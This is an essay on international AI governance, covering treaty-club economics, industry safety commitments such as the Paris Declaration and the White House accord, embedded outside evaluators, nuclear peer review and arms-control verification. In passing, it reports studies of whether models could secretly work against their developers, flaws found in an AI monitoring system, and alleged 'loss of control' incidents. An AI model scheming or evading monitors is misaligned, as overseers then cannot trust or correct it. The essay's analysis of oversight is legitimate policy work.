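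Each state that joins enlarges the club, which can then attract others. Say that a second state holds 12% of the market and would pay 2.5 to comply. If the club already holds 30%, that state joins, because exclusion would cost it 3. The club now holds 42%, and the first state joins as well. The founders therefore do best to begin with large markets where compliance is cheap, or to make it cheap by paying part of the cost.

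The OECD described how countries joined the Montreal Protocol at an accelerating rate, as each new member shrank the market left to outsiders. The protocol's fund for developing countries brought in India and China, and after that its restrictions on trade with non-members gave nearly every other country a reason to join. In Wagner's (2016) model of how such treaties form, countries join sooner when members give each other benefits and later when benefits reach non-members.

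The following cases use the same arithmetic.

| The state's situation | It joins once the club holds |
|---|---|
| Market access is worth 10 and compliance costs 4 | More than 40% of the market |
| A fund pays half the cost of compliance | More than 20% |
| A rival club with 20% of the market would exclude it for joining | More than 60% |
| A rival club with 30% of the market would exclude it for joining | Never, since more than 70% would be needed |
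| The state makes most of what it needs, so access is worth only 3 | Never |

In this example, a rival club is as great an obstacle as a high cost of compliance. WAICO, the organisation China is building in Shanghai, does not exclude anyone from trade. But if China and its partners began to penalise states for accepting an American-led certificate, many countries would lose more by joining than by staying out.

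Exclusion also harms the members, who lose suppliers and customers. A club with 30% of the market would cut itself off from the other 70% if it carried out its threat. A small club's threat is therefore weak and damaging to its own members, and outsiders may doubt that the club would act on it.

### What access to AI could depend on

AI offers several benefits that members could withhold from outsiders, but different states and companies control them.

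| Benefit | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few companies, and governments including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | Smuggling; a target state can develop its own chips |
| Cloud computing | Mainly American companies and their government | Customers can turn to Chinese providers |
| Access to frontier models | Developers and their home governments | Nobody can withhold an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download |
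| A share of AI revenue | Developers and the governments that tax them | Those who hold the money have little reason to give it up |
| Help with safety | National testing institutes and developers | Withholding it leaves members less safe too |

Access to chips is the strongest of these incentives. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that many steps in AI chip production can each be carried out by only one to three companies in the world. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. Cloud access is easier to withdraw than a chip that a customer already owns, because the provider keeps the hardware and can close the account.

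A government can also cut off models quickly, as the US order against Anthropic showed in June. But that episode may have made access to American models a weaker inducement to join, because a state has to trust that Washington will not withdraw it for unrelated reasons. How a body could provide such access safely is a separate problem.

Money is the most flexible incentive because every state can use it. The ozone fund reimburses costs that experts can estimate, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. A share in AI revenue would be a payment for cooperation, with no natural limit on what a state could ask for. States could agree more easily on funding for regulators, testing equipment and training.

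Most of this works poorly on China, which already makes its own AI chips and frontier models. China would still benefit from the chips it cannot buy, but each restriction gives it more reason to develop replacements, so the threat of withholding chips weakens with use. South Korea was also becoming self-sufficient in CFCs, but it depended on exports and joined the ozone treaty. A self-sufficient AI power might also depend on exports, so restrictions on selling Chinese AI products abroad could still have an effect after chip controls had stopped working, provided that enough large markets took part.

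But China must also be able to regain access by complying. Under the ozone treaty, even a non-member could keep trading if it stayed within the limits. Trager and colleagues expected that buyers would need an AI certificate to get controlled technology, but that a certificate would probably not be enough, because governments also consider their rivalry with the buyer. If China obtained a certificate and the United States still refused to sell it advanced chips, China would have gained nothing from the certificate.

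The United States is hard to persuade for the opposite reason. It controls many of these benefits and would not withhold them from itself. Other countries have some influence, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential to making the chips that American companies design, and the EU is a large market for American AI. But these governments rely on American military protection and would probably not use their influence on the United States to force it into a treaty.

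### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposed connecting four institutions through access to chips. The first is national regulation. A company planning a very large training run would have to notify its government, protect the model's weights, accept audits of its data centres and share the results of its safety tests. A company that refused would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for the run.

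The second is an International AI Agency, which would grow out of the existing network of national AI institutes. It would align national rules, check whether states apply them and eventually try out inspections of data centres. It would also promote research and the sharing of AI's benefits.

The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell advanced chips only to states whose regulation the agency had certified. Each chip would have a unique number in a register, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Lastly, the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out frontier training runs in a joint project.

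A middle-income country that wants a large data centre but makes no chips would have good reason to take part, because it would gain the right to import chips by passing a law and accepting the agency's checks. An American ally could also get a place in the joint project. The United States would lead that project and keep the most advanced work among allies, which addresses its fear of losing its lead better than a common ceiling would. However, the present administration would still have to accept the kind of international agency it says it rejects.

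The plan is weakest at persuading China to join. Belfield's steps for the joint project put agreements with adversaries last, after members have brought their remaining projects into it. Until then, China might see the chip agreement as a stricter form of the existing export controls and the joint project as an alliance to beat it. So the plan offers the strongest inducements to the countries least likely to build a dangerous frontier model. It could still prevent companies from moving to unregulated countries, which is worth doing even without China.

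Belfield also assumed that progress in AI will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing power. He wrote that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary. He expected the institutions to take years or decades to build.

### Starting small or inviting everyone

A small group can agree faster and on stricter rules because it has fewer interests to reconcile. A universal body has more legitimacy and does not have to persuade outsiders later to accept rules they did not write. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to pursue both. A global summit would set milestones, and within six months governments would settle the organisation's structure. Meanwhile, a smaller group could start on its own, and the prospect of being left out might make the others more willing to agree.

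The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best argument for starting with a small group of members. The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries founded it, and its standards now apply almost everywhere. But most of the countries subject to those standards had little choice about accepting them. An AI body founded the same way would confirm many developing countries' complaint that others make the rules for them.

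Developing countries took little part in the early negotiations on the ozone treaty, but their later demands led to the creation of its fund. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of each group. Founders who expect others to join later should therefore reserve some money and votes to offer them. The ozone treaty also began with moderate limits, which its members tightened as the science and the substitutes improved, so a broad membership need not keep the rules weak permanently.

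For AI, the choice of founders matters more than their number. A group of American allies could agree quickly on demanding rules, but it might drive China to strengthen a rival club. The United States and China together have most of the computing power, but they are also the two countries that find it hardest to trust each other. An agreement between them could do the most to reduce the danger from frontier models, though the other 191 UN members would have had no part in it.

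### Treaties that wait for enough members

A minimum-participation clause allows states to sign a treaty that binds them only once enough others, or particular named states, have joined. It is meant for governments that would accept restraint only if others did too. The ozone treaty required ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986 of the chemicals it controlled. The United States and the European Community each accounted for about 30% of consumption among the major users listed by the OECD, so the target would have been very hard to meet if either had stayed out.

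The club example shows how the clause helps. Suppose the founders hold 30% of the market and three other states hold 6% each. Complying would cost each of the three 4, and each would gain 5 in safety, but only if all three joined. None wants to join first, because a lone newcomer would pay 4 to keep market access worth 3. If the treaty takes effect only once its members hold 48% of the market, all three can sign without that risk, and each then pays 4 for safety worth 5. A state that later left would face a club with 42% of the market, so it would save 4 but lose market access worth 4.2 and the added safety.

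A state whose membership is indispensable can delay a treaty or demand concessions in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could not take effect until countries responsible for 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States withdrew in 2001, the protocol could not reach this threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support Russian entry into the World Trade Organization.

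Requiring ratification by particular named states is riskier still. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and after thirty years it is still not in force. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories did set up a preparatory organisation that runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, so a body that measures and reports can begin work before its treaty is in force.

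In an AI treaty, a percentage threshold could hide the same problem. The United States has 75% of the computing power that the UN panel counted, and China has 15%. If the treaty needed states with two thirds of that computing power to join before it took effect, the United States would have a veto, but the treaty could take effect without China. Only a threshold above 85% would require both countries to join, and either could then block the treaty.

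Negotiators could reduce this risk by applying the clause to only some duties. Members lose little by reporting incidents and sharing test methods even if a rival stays out, so these duties could begin with a few states. A limit on training could take effect only once both the United States and China had joined. This would protect early members from the unilateral restraint that American opponents of a pause warn about, but either power could still delay the strictest rules by refusing to join.

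## Why AI companies would accept international oversight

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but AI companies own the models, employ the people who understand them and hold most of the evidence about how they behave. A government that promises to report dangerous capabilities can do so only if a company measures them and shares the results. Governments can require this of their own companies by law, but the US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements.

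### What a company gains and what it risks

A company that sells the same model in a hundred countries would rather pass one set of tests than many. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it wants technical practices that governments, companies and assessors can use across jurisdictions. A recognised certificate would also help companies sell to customers such as banks and hospitals, which cannot examine a model themselves. The sudden US order against Anthropic in June showed the value of predictable rules.

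For AI companies, the greatest benefit of international oversight may be assurance that their rivals follow the same rules. Suppose thorough testing delays each release by two months. A company that tests alone gives its competitors two months to win its customers, but if they all test, none falls behind. Like states, companies therefore need to know that their rivals are not cheating. If certified states barred imports of AI from uncertified ones, companies would also have a commercial reason to want their home government to join.

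However, companies fear that oversight would expose their secrets. To judge how dangerous a model is, an evaluator may need to know how the company trained it, which is also what a competitor would most like to know. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this overlap as a key sticking point in negotiations between companies and evaluators. Companies would also fear that an international inspector might report to a foreign government.

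An evaluation can also increase a company's legal liability, because a report describing a danger is proof that the company knew about it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its safety record. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident just one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such claims may not want outsiders to document its failures. It would have more reason to allow independent evaluation if courts treated it as evidence of proper care.

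Competition law also gives companies that want to slow AI development a reason to prefer binding rules to a private agreement. Rivals may usually develop common tests together, but an agreement to slow development could count as a cartel. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases, although the three had not fixed prices. An agreement to delay dangerous AI would have a better purpose, but the companies could not be sure that a court would accept it. A law requiring the delay would largely remove this uncertainty.

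### The Paris Declaration and the White House accord

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine states and the heads of nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

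Canada's government published a different list, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). It names only six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but adds the company Sakana AI and four civil society organisations. The declaration is open to new signatories, so those three states may have joined slightly later.

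The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Nvidia, xAI and all Chinese developers are also missing from the Dutch list. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

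Under the declaration, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their commitment to independent evaluation is weaker. They promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives evaluators little access could keep doing so and still comply.

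Developers make a firmer commitment on shutdown, promising mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering these stages matters because the publicly known incidents of 2026 happened during testing, before the models reached customers. But the developers did not agree on when they would have to use these mechanisms, and the words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models.

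The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They set no deadline and named no body that must receive reports. In return for the companies' promises, governments undertook to protect whistleblowers. They also recognised the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, so that companies have legal certainty.

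An international body could make most use of the companies' commitment to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". If enough of those authorities recognised the body's standards, the commitment would cover those standards without a new agreement.

Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls and a team to check them, uses an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

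The accord does not provide for a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company can choose an evaluator and agree on what the evaluator will examine. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which governments could later make law.

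Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the American accord and the international declaration. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting, but the company signed only in Paris. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted outside auditors under the accord but have not joined the declaration. They may object to its content or may not want to commit before their own government does.

### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

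The companies had made similar promises before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

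| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, later 20 | 6 | 9 |
| Outside evaluation | Companies take it into account as appropriate | Each company works with an outside auditor or evaluator | Companies support it where appropriate |
| Stopping a model | No development or deployment above the company's own risk thresholds | No specific rule | Companies must be able to shut down models they control |
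| Who sets the standards | Each company | The companies, at regular meetings | National authorities, under a common framework still to come |

By March 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All 12 were Seoul signatories, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline. Publishing a framework is also the easiest part to check. No one can know whether a company would stop development at its own threshold until it reaches one, and the company can change the threshold before then.

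Anthropic, for example, decided by itself to change one of its safety commitments, though the change may have been sensible. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released its first model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original promise, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level. The original promise had also included tests for early warning signs.

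A broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible long-term plans for managing risk. The institute campaigns for stricter controls, and its index graded companies' general safety practices, so it is only indirect evidence about the Seoul commitments. Together with the missed deadline, the index suggests that voluntary commitments get companies to publish policies but do much less to make them accept outside control.

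### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge. Such embedded evaluators work inside a company and can follow how it trains and uses its models. Earlier evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model from outside.

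Companies had already given some outsiders more access than that. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Google and Meta cooperated with METR but did not sign in Paris, so whether a company signed does not reliably show how much access it gives.

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrow redactions, which METR could publicly dispute, but it could not veto METR's findings.

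METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of these terms. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the investigation took 11 weeks, so it must have begun before the September pledge. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

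On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might already have crossed. Embedded evaluators can therefore publicly contradict the company that hosts them, although outsiders cannot fully check who is right.

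OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The terms of the agreements are narrower than Altman's pledge, as the table shows.

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access like that of internal risk assessors | No company veto; METR can dispute redactions |
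| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs the company's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks examining the company's own tests of model behaviour | No results on models used only internally |
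| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR, OpenAI's fourth assessor, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look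 independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) criticised OpenAI's power to approve assessors and choose whom they interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the article's description.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That is the check a future international body would most need, and the one that matters most to rivals, who would otherwise have to take OpenAI's word that it bears the same burdens as they do.

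Evaluators' publication rights have nevertheless improved. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required the company's approval before publication. In a pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. By November, METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI could at least tell readers when redactions weakened a report.

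### Peer review in the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies accepted a much more demanding form of outside review after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and every company that runs a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. About every two years, INPO's staff and engineers from other companies inspect each plant and rate it. The ratings are confidential, but INPO announces them to the industry's chief executives, so a poorly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers.

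Financial incentives reinforce this pressure. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also gives each reactor owner a direct financial interest in how safely the others operate. If an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, every owner must contribute, up to a limit of more than $100 million per reactor.

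INPO had the backing of a regulator with legal powers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives soon left. Peer review gave the board a detailed account of what was wrong, but the owner acted on it only after the Commission had closed the plant.

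AI companies share one motive for accepting oversight with nuclear operators, because a serious accident at one company could bring strict regulation for all. But no insurer makes cover for frontier developers depend on a common safety rating, and insurers have few past losses from which to calculate premiums. No US regulator has licensed frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Nuclear companies also mostly sold electricity in separate regions in 1979, so they lost little by teaching each other how to run a plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a company that shares a lesson about safe training may also show its rivals how to train a better model.

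Governments could require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand evaluations and charge careless companies more. But insurers could not cover a catastrophe whose losses exceeded their funds, so a state would have to bear the largest losses or cap liability.

Peer review can also cross political divides. After the Chernobyl accident, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, and it still organises reviews in the United States, Russia and China. No worldwide regulator or insurer backs the association, and it keeps its reviews confidential. An AI equivalent could help companies learn from each other's accidents, but it would give governments little assurance that a rival country's companies were complying with a treaty.

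### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) described rapid growth in American laws on these organisations. California adopted a system for designating them in September 2026 but does not require developers to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months.

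An international body would struggle to hire enough specialists of its own, a problem these laws could solve. The body could instead set standards for the national organisations, check samples of their work and publish the results. Companies would keep dealing with evaluators they know, and foreign governments would have some protection against lenient evaluators.

Under such a system, an international body could reduce repeated testing by accepting tests of the model itself and leaving each country to examine how people use it there. Companies would not receive a single certificate valid everywhere. Kalkar and colleagues argued that a finding should apply only to the version and use that evaluators examined, and should not transfer automatically to another jurisdiction. A model that is safe in one country may behave differently in another language or when connected to other systems.

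The evaluators' dependence on the companies is harder to resolve. Kalkar and colleagues pointed out that companies invite or pay for most outside evaluations and so control the terms. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome report may not be invited back. The four researchers work for organisations that have an interest in this market, but the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI support their claim.

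Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access to models as well as for money. Anthropic is paying Accenture for an embedded evaluation while the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties. METR refuses payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. A nonprofit that studies frontier models cannot do its work if developers withdraw that access.

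An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI body could charge developers a fee and assign evaluators in the same way. But far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model than can measure factory pollution, and companies would resist giving their secrets to evaluators they had not chosen.

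### Sincere concern or protection from competitors

Supporters of the companies' calls for oversight can point to concessions the companies have made. Anthropic let METR publish findings that alarmed many people and contradicted the company's judgement. When Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company supported him, although all of them earn money from better models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips that developers buy to go faster, so a slowdown would reduce its sales without protecting it from rivals.

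Critics reply that established companies can afford rules that would ruin a newcomer. A $10 million evaluation would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $50 million. Biometric Update warned that broad testing requirements before release would burden smaller developers and delay legitimate security research. It cited a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University to impose extra duties only where a model combines serious cyber capability with foreseeable exposure, which would spare most small companies.

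The Paris Declaration does not fit the critics' account well. Its signatories include smaller companies such as Cohere, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face. The last three publish or host open-weight models, and all four would have much to lose from rules written to protect the largest developers. However, the declaration's weak wording committed them to little, so their signatures do not show that they would accept mandatory testing.

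An executive may sincerely fear an accident and still prefer rules that suit the company, so both views can be right. Outsiders can learn more from what a company accepts against its own interests. Letting someone else choose the evaluator, or publishing a finding that delays a profitable release, would disadvantage a large developer without burdening a small one. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings but still chooses its evaluators. OpenAI has kept more control than its chief executive promised.

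## Dual-use technology and what can be controlled

Even if every important state and company took part, an AI body would still have to stop harmful uses of AI without stopping useful ones. The same chips can train a model for medicine or for cyberattacks, and one model can often be used for both. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem with nuclear fuel, industrial chemicals and vaccines, and their successes and failures suggest which parts of AI a body could realistically control.

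### Two meanings of dual use

In arms control and export law, a technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications. A rocket, for example, can carry a satellite or a warhead. In biology and AI safety, people often use the term for a technology that can do both good and harm, whoever uses it. The two meanings overlap only partly, since some military uses of AI are beneficial, such as planning medical evacuations, and some civilian uses are harmful, such as committing fraud with a commercial model.

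The difference between military and criminal uses of AI affects what an international body can do. A treaty on military AI would not cover criminal use, and a body that has to leave out military matters, as the UN's scientific panel does, cannot examine how armies use AI. Most proposals for an AI body aim to prevent harm in general, but governments will also ask how the rules and inspections would affect their armed forces.

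A general-purpose technology has a very wide range of uses, whether or not any are dangerous. Highly enriched uranium is dual-use but has few uses besides bombs and certain reactors. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose, so a rule aimed at its dangerous uses affects far more ordinary activity than a rule on uranium does.

### Which weapons states have managed to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that two properties of a technology affect how easily agreements can limit it. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how and where people build and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. The other is how widely armies and businesses use it, because an inspector checking one weapon will also see much else if the technology is widespread.

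| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements with no inspectors, or with restricted access for them |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear and chemical technology: intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

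Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Because some changed category over time, the study covered 29 cases. In five cases, the technology had many uses and its military and civilian versions looked alike. States reached an arms control agreement on only one of these, biotechnology. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

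Satellites changed in the opposite direction. In 1967 American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. A decade later, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round the Soviets wanted to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Hostility alone does not explain this failure, because the same two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979.

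Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to belong with the five hardest cases and called the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. This forecast goes beyond their data, which left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors. AI is mostly a technology of that kind. The forecast also concerns rules that separate military AI from civilian AI, whereas a limit on every training run above a certain size would apply whatever the model was for. Such a limit would restrict more civilian work, though, and inspectors could still see secrets while checking compliance.

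One suggested alternative is to regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Others can observe the effects of an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, without inspecting anyone's models. But states can then respond only after the damage is done, which is little help if a single failure could be catastrophic.

Whether rivals agree on arms control can depend on domestic politics as well as technology. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make such agreements possible.

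### Inspections that reveal too much

States rarely limit their weapons, even though they could remove the fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that states refuse such inspections because inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy, such as where a base is weak or how good other weapons are.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by using what it learns to attack or out-arm the other than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. If monitoring revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the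 monitored state could safely allow enough monitoring to make detection almost certain.

In the two-state example of racing and restraint, when racing alone had a payoff of 10, inspectors had to catch at least 7/9 of cheating to deter it, so catching half was not enough. Suppose neither government will allow inspections that catch more than half, because more thorough inspections would reveal how its best models work. The two governments then cannot reach an agreement. If engineers found a way to protect those secrets, so that both governments could tolerate inspections that catch 4/5 of cheating, an agreement would become possible.

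Coe and Vaynman found this dilemma in three different settings. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to check that Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The great powers managed to limit battleships, which spies could count in shipyards, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

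In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but nobody could confirm this, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Iraq is an imperfect example, because Saddam also had a plan to hide: he intended to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

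How much inspectors need to see depends on what a treaty limits. Coe and Vaynman compared a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into bombs. Inspectors can check production by visiting a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check for bomb-making. In AI, measuring how much compute a large data centre uses would likewise reveal less than finding out what each model is for.

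The dilemma is sharper for AI in one respect, because someone with full access to a model's weights can copy the model, whereas an inspector who studies a missile cannot take it home. Evaluators and companies already try to separate the two kinds of knowledge, for instance by not telling METR's staff at Anthropic how the models are designed.

### How three treaties handle dual use

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five security agreements to draw lessons for AI. Three of them take different approaches to technology that also has peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks nuclear material, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans activities based on their purpose, and the Biological Weapons Convention does the same but has no inspectors.

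Nuclear safeguards work much like a bank audit. The operator of a plant records how much nuclear material it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors check the records, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 540 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 10 kg.

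The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives this as 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These amounts allow for losses in processing. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

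Measurement errors limit this method at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on the books alone, so they also watch how the material moves through the plant.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and made over 3,000 checks at more than 1,300 sites. But accounting covers only material that inspectors know about. Iran hid nuclear work until the early 2000s, and the IAEA could not determine whether material from that work was still outside safeguards. Accounting also depends on access. After the Israeli and American attacks, Iran's inventory of highly enriched uranium was overdue for checking by the end of July 2025. In November the IAEA (2025) had still not received Iran's report on the damaged plants and their material.

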